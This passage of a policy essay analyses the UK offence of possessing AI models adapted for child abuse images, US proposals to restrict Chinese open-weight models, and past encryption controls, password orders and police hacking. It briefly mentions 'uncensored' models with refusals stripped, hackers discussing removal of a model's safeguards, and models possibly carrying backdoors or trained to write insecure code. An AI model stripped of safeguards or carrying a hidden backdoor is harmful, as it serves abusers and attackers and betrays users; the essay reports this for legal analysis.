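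A stranger in a chat group for AI hobbyists sends Carol the same file. If she deletes it the same day, she should have a good defence, but her phone may have copied it to an online backup. In guidance on pornography offences in the same Act, the Ministry of Justice (2026) says that possession generally means custody or control, that it includes files in a cloud account, and that it continues for as long as a person keeps the file. If courts read section 72 in the same way, Carol will have to delete the backup too, and anyone who already owns such a model will have to get rid of it by the time the offence starts.

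### Where the line is unclear

Real models are often harder to classify than these. Many hobbyists use "uncensored" models, from which somebody has removed every refusal. That person may have wanted lawful adult pornography or disliked being refused, but the changed model will also produce abuse images more readily. Section 72 does not require abuse images to be the main or only purpose of the change. A court would have to decide whether a person who removes all limits has adapted the model for everything it can then do.

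The offence is also hard to apply to add-on files that reproduce one person's face. A father might train one on holiday photographs of his daughter to put her in a birthday card, and an offender might train one to make abuse images of her. The two files could contain nearly the same numbers, so their purpose would have to be inferred from other evidence, such as messages, a sales page or other files. Models trained on Japanese-style cartoons raise a similar question, because some of that art sexualises characters who look young, and obscene cartoons count as abuse images in England.

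It's also unclear whose view of the model's purpose counts. Prosecutors might have to show what the person who adapted the model intended, which is hard if that person is anonymous and lives abroad. Or it might be enough that any sensible observer would see what the model is for.

### Fake intimate images of adults

Parliament answered that question for a related offence in section 99 of the Act, which covers tools for making fake intimate images of a person, usually called nudification apps. A tool is covered if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was made or supplied for that use. The maximum sentence is three years, and the section has been in force since 29 June 2026. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on enforcing it.

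Section 99 does not make possession a crime, so someone who downloads a nudification model and never uses it has done nothing illegal. But it has been an offence since 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), to create a fake intimate image of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one, without the depicted adult's consent.

The difference is sensible because adults can consent to such pictures, so a tool for making them has some lawful uses, whereas a model made for child abuse images has almost none outside police work and research. Section 99 gives makers and suppliers a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. A company running a website can take such steps more easily than a developer who publishes weights.

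| | Section 72 (images of children) | Section 99 (fake intimate images) |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting or supplying | Crime | Crime |
| Possessing | Crime | Not covered |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

### Permission to test models

To test whether a model will produce child abuse images, a developer has to prompt it for them. If the model produces any, the developer may have committed the offence of making an indecent pseudo-photograph. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law either blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to serious legal risk, so they could not check whether their safeguards worked. Section 72 would add to the problem, because researchers have to possess a model adapted for abuse in order to study it.

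Sections 111 and 112 therefore let the government make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The original bill allowed this defence only for child abuse image generators. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, announced in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The government can charge fees, attach conditions to each authorisation, and make breaking those conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Its press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers.

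These sections came into force in June 2026, but they only let ministers make regulations, and ministers appear not to have made any. Until they do, testers have no new protection. If section 72 came into force before the regulations, an academic with a collection of abusive models would have to rely on the defence for preventing crime. That might well succeed, but only after an arrest and a charge. Section 72 lacks the general defence, available for several of the older offences, of having a "legitimate reason" to possess the material.

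Testing under these sections is also voluntary. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted more. An amendment from Baroness Kidron, in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, would have made providers assess the risk that people would use their services to create abuse images. Providers regulated by Ofcom would have had to report any risk within two working days. The final version of section 72 does not include her amendment. A duty like that might do more about general models, which section 72 does not cover, though it would work best with hosted services.

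### Unlocking phones at the border

The Act also gives border officers a new power, which has applied since it became law on 29 April 2026. If they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a traveller is carrying a device with child abuse images on it, they can make the traveller unlock it for a scan. Customs law previously let them demand the device but not the passcode. Refusing without reasonable cause is now obstruction, for which officers can arrest the traveller and seize the device for a full forensic search. (Orders to disclose passwords in ordinary police investigations come under a different law.)

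The scan takes about 15 seconds and compares files on the device with a police database of known abuse images. It does not download anything or show the officer other content, so it intrudes much less than a manual search. But like the lists that platforms use, the database doesn't include newly generated pictures. The scan also doesn't look for models. Suspicion that someone is carrying a generator would not by itself justify a scan. The scan would help against AI offenders mainly when they also carry known photographs, including ones they used for training.

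In trials that relied on consent, roughly 80% of travellers agreed to a scan. Officers examined 44 devices and obtained useful intelligence from 70% of them, or about 31. A third of that intelligence, from perhaps ten devices, was relevant to protecting children. These are high rates for a border check, but the factsheet does not explain how officers chose the travellers or how many cases ended in conviction. About 13 people unlocked their devices and officers learned nothing useful. If officers begin to act on weaker suspicions, the number of people searched without result will probably grow faster than the number of offenders caught.

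### Acting before anyone shares an image

The IWF's figures show why the government wanted to act earlier. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. The charity also found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. These numbers depend partly on where analysts look, and they leave out anything that people keep private, but extra searching is unlikely to explain all of the increase in videos.

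Removing these pictures one at a time is slow, and a single model can produce any number of new ones. A law against possessing the model lets police act before the owner has made or shared an image. It also helps when police find a specialised model on a computer but no pictures, because the owner has deleted or encrypted them.

The larger benefit may come from pursuing sellers. They have to advertise, so they are much easier to find than people who generate pictures alone at home. If police seize a seller's records, section 72 also gives them grounds to investigate the buyers, since buying an adapted model would itself be evidence of a crime. Without a possession offence, a customer list might not justify any search warrants.

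However, customer lists can include innocent people. In Operation Ore, which began in 2002, British police worked through about 7,250 names from the payment records of an American website that sold access to abuse images. They obtained 1,451 convictions and removed around 140 children from suspected danger. But some people on the list were victims of credit card fraud, and officers searched homes and seized computers before establishing this. Buyers of AI models may pay in cryptocurrency, which would leave police with fewer names, though not necessarily more reliable ones.

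Section 72 does not make it easier to find people who get a model privately and never share what they make. They can also adapt a general model themselves, which is a crime under the section but leaves no seller or payment to trace. Some people seem likely to switch from buying models to making them, although those who lack the skill would at least be unable to.

The offence is also difficult to prove in practice. An examiner cannot tell what a model is for by reading its weights. The file's name and download page may help, but anyone can rename a file or merge it with another model. Otherwise the examiner has to run the model and see what it produces, and many general models will produce something illegal if someone tries hard enough. Prosecutors are therefore likely to rely on ordinary evidence from the rest of the device, including search history, messages and written prompts. An innocent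 person with a large collection of downloaded models could lose their computer for months while the police check whether any are illegal.

Punishing people who make or supply adapted models seems well worthwhile, because it is easy to justify and hardly affects private life. The case for punishing possession is less clear, and depends on whether police use the offence to follow up sellers' records or mainly add it to charges against people already caught with images. In the second case it would prevent very little, because those people already face up to ten years in prison for making the images.

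### Interest from other countries

No other country seems to have enacted a close copy. In July 2025 Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian parliament, introduced a bill to ban downloading or supplying technology designed to create child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. The European Parliament voted in June 2025 to cover AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse in a revision of EU criminal law. The word "primarily" would resolve some doubts about uncensored models in their owners' favour, but would also give sellers a reason to advertise other uses. The IWF was still calling for EU action when it published its figures for the first half of 2026.

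## American proposals to stop people downloading Chinese models

Britain's possession offence covers only models made or altered for abuse, but American politicians have proposed restricting general-purpose models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, because they come from China. The politicians worry mainly about dependence on Chinese technology, hidden security flaws and the copying of American models, and less about what individual users do. So far the government has ordered its civilian agencies to remove one Chinese company's products. No federal law stops a private person from downloading a Chinese model and running it at home.

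### Senator Hawley's import ban

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* nine days after DeepSeek published R1. The bill would ban importing AI technology from China and exporting it there, along with joint research and some investment. Hawley's office gave the aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity" in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*.

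The import ban is the part of the bill that could affect users. It would prohibit anyone from importing AI technology "developed or produced" in China, starting 180 days after the bill became law. The text does not use the word "download", but 404 Media, in *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*, interpreted the ban as covering anyone who knowingly downloads a Chinese model. The maximum penalty, borrowed from export-control law, would be 20 years in prison, a $1 million fine or both.

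That reading is plausible, because the bill's definition of technology includes software. But the bill defines "export" and not "importation", and many Americans get Chinese models from Hugging Face, an American company. Whoever put a copy on a server in Virginia has arguably imported it, but it isn't clear that the next person to download it from there imports anything. The Commerce Department would have had to settle this in regulations. The bill also doesn't ban possession, so people who downloaded a model before the deadline could keep it.

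Only wilful violations could lead to prison, but civil fines would not require wilfulness. Export-control law sets these fines at up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, before adjustment for inflation. Somebody could therefore owe a large fine for downloading a model without knowing where it came from. This could realistically happen, because anyone can fine-tune a Chinese model and publish the result under another name.

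*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill defines AI so broadly that it accidentally covers all software. It also points out that Chinese engineers have contributed to PyTorch and NumPy, which AI developers everywhere use. Companies already struggle to trace where their code comes from, and the Justice and Commerce Department teams that would enforce the ban are small. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told 404 Media that the bill was "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China.

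The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us showed no further action by June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout 2026) reports that even sceptics rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models from early in the year. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers collected on an industrial scale from Anthropic's Fable, a practice called distillation, and of using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that the government might respond with sanctions or by adding companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Both accusations concern how Moonshot made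 the model, not what Americans do with it after downloading it.

Officials were already discussing restrictions before Kratsios spoke. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* summarises an Axios report of 20 July on several plans the administration had shelved because of their effect on the market. These included adding more Chinese developers to the Entity List and issuing an official security warning against their models. Officials had also drafted an executive order to make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. Axios's sources thought procurement rules, threats and public pressure might persuade companies to drop the models without a ban. Senator Tom Cotton wanted a ban for federal agencies and contractors. According to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*,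 he argued that the models might contain backdoors and that auditing them gives only limited assurance.

More than 230 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Besides citing the familiar benefits for small firms and private data, they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They admitted that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but said prohibition was the wrong response.

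Many of the signatories profit from open weights. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware, Hugging Face distributes the files, and DoorDash uses Kimi for some internal tasks. OpenAI's signature is more surprising because free models compete with the hosted ones it sells, although it also publishes open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied supporting a ban and called for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

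### What the government has adopted

The Department of Homeland Security issued its order on DeepSeek on 24 July but did not publish it until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' products that use its models. Agencies can request exceptions, and national security systems are exempt. Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) notes that the order does not cover private computers.

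Several bills would go further, though still only for government use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop American companies from selling federal agencies software built on restricted Chinese models. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would ban the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or any model substantially derived from them. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has another bill covering AI from all "foreign adversary" countries. Congress had not passed it when *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) appeared in October.

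In November, Reuters reported a milder proposal in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. Officials hoped to discourage such use without a new restriction that would anger the industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Disclosure would not reduce users' privacy, but it would do nothing about people who misuse a model, since they have no reason to disclose it.

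Two days later, Moolenaar and Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models. They had begun the inquiry in April, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they compare the models to the Chinese telecoms equipment that Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. They concede that a model is harder to trace than equipment, because people can download it once, rename it and build it into other products.

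*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want the government to support American open-weight models and to evaluate Chinese ones systematically. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of the listed recommendations would punish a person for downloading a model at home.

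| Measure | Who it affects | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's import ban | Anyone importing Chinese AI | In committee, June 2026 |
| DeepSeek removal order | Federal civilian agencies | In force |
| China FIREWALL Act | Agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
| Clause in the Senate defence bill | Defense Department | Not law in mid-October 2026 |
| Disclosure plan | Companies using Chinese models | Under discussion, November 2026 |
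| House committees' proposals | Mainly agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators | Recommendations only |

The administration has been more willing to restrict hardware. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports on new rules, issued in November, that limit remote access to advanced American chips and servers. The rules may make it harder for Chinese companies to train their next models but don't affect copies of existing ones.

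### Why existing law does not reach a download

Once the Commerce Department puts a foreign company on the Entity List, American firms generally need a licence to send it goods, software or technology. Stout explains that a listing does not stop an American from downloading a model the company has published. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is already on the list, yet Tom's Hardware reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model. A listing can still cut a developer off from American chips and make its customers nervous.

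Ordinary export rules don't do much to stop people downloading Chinese models either. They control what leaves the United States or passes to foreigners, and they generally exclude software that anyone can freely obtain. The government was able to use them against Anthropic in June 2026 because the company had kept its weights private and was selling access to its models.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also gives the president emergency powers over foreign trade. Congress exempted "informational materials" from those powers to protect works such as foreign books and films. Courts relied on the exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The government could argue that a model's weights are a working tool rather than information, but no court seems to have decided the question.

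Congress could avoid these obstacles by passing a new law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, but that law penalised app stores and hosting companies, not people who had the app on their phones. The Commerce Department's 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky similarly stopped sales and updates without punishing existing users. Stout thinks restrictions on services and transactions are most likely to survive in court. A law that punished individuals for downloading would face a harder First Amendment challenge, because American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech.

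### Would a ban through hosts and cloud companies work?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants to ban any that fail a government safety review, wherever they come from. The government's voluntary reviews apparently exclude open-weight models, and *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes including them. MacCarthy argues the ban would be enforceable because people have to download the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on rented servers, and American law can reach the companies that provide both. Some offenders would evade the ban, as they do with bans on guns and child abuse images, but governments still consider those bans worthwhile.

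Tony Peng, a reporter whom MacCarthy quotes, disagrees. Once a developer publishes a model, copies spread around the world in minutes, so he expects a ban to stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers" while criminals abroad download the model anyway. Whether he is right depends largely on who is using the model.

MacCarthy is mostly right about casual users. Few home computers can run a model as large as K3, so most individuals would need an app, a website or a rented server. Tom's Hardware points out that a VPN, which disguises a user's location, gets round a blocked website, but that missing apps and refused payments are effective restrictions. Smaller models are harder to restrict because they run on ordinary computers and people can share them directly. A casual abuser could also switch to an American open-weight model. Banning models because they are Chinese would therefore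 lead more abusers to switch models than MacCarthy's proposal to ban dangerous models from any country.

Companies would probably obey a ban almost completely, since they have lawyers, auditors and employees who might report them. But they are the users least likely to commit fraud or make abusive images, so their obedience would prevent little misuse. The ban would also be expensive for them. DeepSeek charges $0.87 for a million tokens of output from its V4-Pro model (a token is a word or part of one), while Anthropic charges $50 for Fable 5. Fable 5 is more capable, so many companies would not need it to replace V4-Pro, but Coinbase's chief executive said that using Chinese models had helped cut its AI spending nearly in half.

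Companies might gain some protection, for instance against a model that its developer had trained to write insecure code. That is a reasonable concern for a power company or a defence contractor. It supports rules about sensitive systems, like those the House chairmen propose, but it is a poor reason to control what people run at home.

Peng is right about determined offenders. The House chairmen cite reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks this autumn with a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American import ban would not apply to an attacker outside the United States. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards within weeks of its release. A hacker inside the country already risks years in prison, so an import charge would add little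 deterrence. The charge might help police when they could not prove an attack, but the offence would also cover a great many innocent people.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also doubts that restricting one model keeps its capabilities out of reach. In April, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Two security firms soon got comparable results from older open-weight models, one of them by running many models in parallel. However, they were testing the same software and already knew it had flaws, which is easier than starting from nothing. A ban might therefore slow some attackers for a while.

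MacCarthy also leaves out an important difference when making the comparison with child abuse images. Nearly everyone who downloads a Chinese model uses it lawfully, whereas almost nobody has a lawful reason to possess those images, so banning them does little harm to innocent people even if the ban catches only some offenders. Limiting the ban on Chinese models to those that fail a safety test would reduce the harm to lawful users, but only if the tests could reliably identify the dangerous models.

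MacCarthy accepts that servers and customers outside the United States are the main difficulty, and proposes cooperating with China on a narrow set of shared dangers. China, unlike the United States, could stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did so for commercial or strategic reasons, though, it might not restrict the models most useful to criminals.

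### Policing hosted models

Stout would leave the published weights alone and concentrate on companies that provide access to models, because they can see accounts, payments and requests and so can prevent misuse most easily. Stout's main example is the copying of American models. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

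In October 2026 Anthropic reported that new defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. Zhou adds that the company put its detection system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate refers to accounts, a provider with 10 million honest customers could still wrongly flag up to 10,000 of them. Anthropic acknowledged that the measures might disrupt legitimate users.

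Better defences might delay the next Chinese model, but they would not stop anyone running K3 on their own hardware. Enforcement could still reach more use of open-weight models than this suggests, because many customers never download the weights. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, were all Chinese. American hosts could watch for fraud or hacking on those services as they do on any other, without anyone searching home computers. They might detect some casual abusers, but determined ones would move to a host that doesn't check or buy their own machines.

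### Regulating use instead of development

"Regulate use, not development" is an older slogan in American debates about AI. The same model can write an advertisement or a scam, so on this view the law should punish the scammer, not the developer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which signed the July letter, has long promoted this view. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a similar argument in 2024 against a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers. Even then, the federal government did not fully accept the argument. The NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them.

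Critics reply that nobody can see how a person uses a local model. Tom's Hardware says the same of companies, which can run a model in a data centre with no internet connection. This is true, but the police can often start from what a user does to other people, as they did with Steven Anderegg. The critics' objection is stronger for private images and mass-casualty attacks, where penalties after the harm are least effective.

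Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, offers a more detailed version of the idea in *Responsibility follows control*. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release a model, and distributors for showing where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it. Companies that build products would be responsible for what the model can access and which actions need human approval, and users for deliberate misuse. Buytaert compares this to road safety, where the law sets standards for car makers, licenses drivers and can hold a bar liable for serving someone already drunk.

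This division works well for companies, which are easy to identify and can change their products. It also gives casual users some protection, since a well-designed product can refuse an action the model would carry out. But a determined offender can run the model without such a product, and the police must then trace the offender without a provider's records.

Buytaert would let a government block a model's release only in exceptional cases. The government would need clear evidence that the model made catastrophic harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access elsewhere. In July, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition. The House chairmen have since cited a September finding by an American developer that Z.ai's newest model can build complete cyberattack tools at roughly the level of Mythos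 Preview. Even if that capability met the first condition, an American ban on downloading the model would probably not meet the second, because its weights were already public outside the United States.

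## Encryption software after it spread

Encryption software scrambles a message or file so that only somebody with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the American government tried to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country. Its export rules treated the software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, and exporting it without a licence could bring ten years in prison. The software spread anyway. Governments then turned from its publishers to suspects who used it, ordering them to disclose passwords and hacking their devices. Britain has recently returned to pressuring a provider.

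### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) for free in June 1991. The program let anyone with a home computer encrypt email so strongly that the police had no practical way to break the encryption. Other people put PGP on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service began a criminal investigation into whether this counted as illegal export. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or explaining why.

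The export rules were easy to get round because they did not cover books. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program. The State Department had also let a cryptography textbook leave the country but refused permission for a floppy disk containing the code printed in it.

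Companies could not use such tricks, so the rules affected them far more. They could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion different keys. A computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, and at 128 bits the same computer would need about 10²⁵ years. American firms therefore sold weak versions to foreign customers, while anyone abroad who wanted strong encryption could download PGP. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare computers.

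### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him in 1992 that he would need a licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held two to one that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that officials could refuse a licence for vague reasons, with no firm deadline and no review by a court.

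The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing. A court dismissed the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But because code also makes a computer do things, the court said the government may regulate that function if it has a substantial enough reason, such as national security. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules on encryption met that test.

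The two cases therefore give weaker support for publishing AI models than people sometimes assume. The Ninth Circuit panel stressed that its ruling covered only source code that people can read, not all software. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. A developer might argue that publishing weights still communicates something to other researchers, much as publishers of 3D-printed gun files have claimed that those files are speech. Neither of the two encryption decisions settles that question.

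### The export rules of 2000

In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls from the State Department, let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review. People who published source code freely didn't need a review and only had to email the government the web address.

The courts had made the old rules look vulnerable, but commercial pressure mattered at least as much. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors, and foreign criminals could buy from those competitors too. Supporters of Chinese open-weight models now make much the same argument about bans that would bind only Americans.

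### Britain's orders to disclose a password

Britain took a different approach in the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*. Part III, which came into force in 2007, lets police who have lawfully obtained someone's encrypted files serve a notice requiring that person to unlock them or hand over the key. Refusing is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse images.

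The police must first consult a specialist government unit, the National Technical Assistance Centre, and then usually need a judge's permission. According to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees the power, police use most notices to ask suspects for the password to a phone seized during their arrest, often in drugs or child exploitation cases. Its inspectors found the applications generally justified.

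The centre's approvals rose from 76 in 2013–14 to 87 in 2015–16 (HM Government, 2017) and 106 in 2017. They fell to 66 in 2018, then doubled to 139 in 2019. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* attributes that increase to suspects protecting their devices better and more police officers knowing about the power. Even at its peak, the power was rarely used for a country of 67 million people.

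Many of the people who receive a notice refuse to comply. The Chief Surveillance Commissioner (2014), who then had the oversight role, reported that judges gave permission in 37 cases in 2013–14 and that police had served 33 notices by the time of the report. Seven people complied and 17 did not, counting some orders left over from the year before. Prosecutors charged 11 people, dropped four of the cases and had won two convictions by then. In 2008–09, the first full year, 11 of the 15 people who received notices refused, and two were convicted.

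A guilty suspect often has good reason to refuse to disclose a password. If the files would prove a crime that carries ten years in prison, the suspect is better off serving two years for withholding the password. In 2018 Stephen Nicholson, a suspect in the murder of a 13-year-old girl in Southampton, received 14 months for withholding his Facebook password. A jury convicted him of the murder the following year on other evidence, and he was sentenced to at least 33 years.

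An innocent person who has really forgotten a password could be punished. The Act deals with this risk fairly well. A suspect who produces enough evidence to raise the issue must be acquitted unless prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that the suspect still had the key. The wording of section 72 gives less protection to a person accused of possessing an AI image generator.

### The Fifth Amendment

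American courts disagree about whether the police can do the same. Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody can be forced to be a witness against themselves in a criminal case. This protects what people know and say, but not physical evidence, so the police may take a suspect's fingerprints or blood. A password is something a person knows, and most courts accept that making suspects say it aloud is forced testimony.

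Prosecutors therefore often ask a judge to order the suspect to type in the password without revealing it. Typing it in also communicates that the suspect knows the password and probably controls the device. But under *Fisher v. United States*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision about tax papers, the government can compel an act like this if what it communicates is already a "foregone conclusion".

Judges differ on what the government must already know. The highest courts of Massachusetts, New Jersey and Illinois require it to show only that the suspect knows the password. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held in 2012 that the government must also know with reasonable certainty what files are on the device. In that case the government's examiner had admitted that the encrypted drives might be empty. Pennsylvania's highest court refused in 2019 to apply the exception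 to passwords at all. The Supreme Court declined to review the New Jersey decision in 2021.

Courts have also disagreed about fingerprint locks. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit let police use a parolee's thumb to unlock his phone. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that forcing a suspect to unlock a phone with his thumb was testimony, because it showed that he controlled the phone.

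Where a court does order decryption, it can keep a person who refuses in jail until they comply. Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police officer suspected of possessing child abuse images, spent more than four years in custody without charge because he did not unlock two encrypted hard drives. An appeals court released him in 2020, with the drives still locked, after deciding that the legal limit on such confinement was 18 months. This system would be much worse than Britain's for someone in Rawls's position who had truly forgotten the password.

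### Hacking suspects' devices

The police can avoid the argument over passwords by reading files on a device before the owner encrypts them or after the owner unlocks them. British law calls this equipment interference. It covers remote hacking and secretly copying a phone's contents during a search, and HM Government says it partly makes up for the intelligence lost through encryption.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counts 3,028 authorisations for targeted equipment interference that year, almost as many as the 3,058 warrants for intercepting communications. The judges who review them refused only eight. The equipment interference total includes the intelligence agencies as well as the police, and one warrant can cover several people or devices, so the total does not show how many phones were hacked.

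The FBI's best-known operation of this kind shows the reach of hacking and some of its drawbacks. In 2015 agents took over Playpen, a child abuse website that hid its users' locations, and ran it for about two weeks while it sent visitors' computers a program that reported their real internet addresses. Using a single warrant, the FBI searched more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. By 2017 it had counted at least 350 arrests in the United States and 548 abroad, and 55 American children identified or rescued.

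But the FBI had itself distributed abuse images to catch the people who viewed them. It also refused to reveal how the program got into people's computers, and prosecutors dropped one case because the judge excluded evidence that the defence could not examine. Any police force that hacks this way has a reason to keep a software flaw secret rather than report it to the manufacturer, and an unrepaired flaw leaves everyone else who uses the software exposed.

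### EncroChat

EncroChat sold phones that sent encrypted messages and could erase themselves when the owner entered a special PIN. A phone cost about €1,000, and six months' service cost €1,500. French police kept finding the phones on members of criminal gangs, and in 2017 they began investigating the company. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) explains that the police discovered the service was using servers in France. In 2020 investigators used those servers to install software on the phones. The software copied stored messages and passed on new ones, so investigators did not have to break the encryption.

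Police in several countries read EncroChat users' messages for about two months before the company noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away. British police announced the first results that summer, which Silicon UK's *EncroChat Shutdown Results In Thousands Of Arrests* lists as 746 arrests and seizures of two tonnes of drugs, 77 guns and £54 million in cash.

By June 2023, Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, reported 6,558 arrests worldwide, 7,134 years of prison sentences and nearly €900 million seized or frozen. Police had also seized 103.5 tonnes of cocaine and 923 weapons. The Record notes that officials did not say which authorities supplied these figures, so outsiders cannot easily check them. Even so, the totals are far larger than anything password orders have achieved.

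The police collected the messages of every user they could reach, more than 60,000 people by Eurojust's estimate. If everyone arrested was a user, about 11% of users had been arrested after three years. Some of the rest may also have been criminals, since a phone at that price with no ordinary calls had limited appeal to law-abiding people. But lawyers, journalists or people hiding from a violent partner might have wanted one, and investigators did not have separate grounds to suspect each person before reading their messages.

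Defendants in several countries challenged the evidence, mostly without success. British law normally bars intercepted messages from trials, but the Court of Appeal in London held in 2021 that these had been taken from the phones' storage, not intercepted in transit. In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German prosecutors could request the data from France without first going to a judge, if German law would have let them do so in a similar domestic case. It also held that criminal courts must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot effectively comment on it and it is likely to be decisive. France has kept the details of the hacking technique secret, which makes it hard for defendants to challenge the evidence.

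Many of EncroChat's customers bought a different phone. Police broke into a rival service, Sky ECC, and shut it down in March 2021. Another rival, Anom, then tripled its active users from about 3,000 to 9,000. The FBI was secretly running Anom, and police arrested more than 800 people when they ended that operation in June. Switching services helped the police only because offenders kept choosing specialised services whose operators the police could infiltrate.

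### Did the police go dark?

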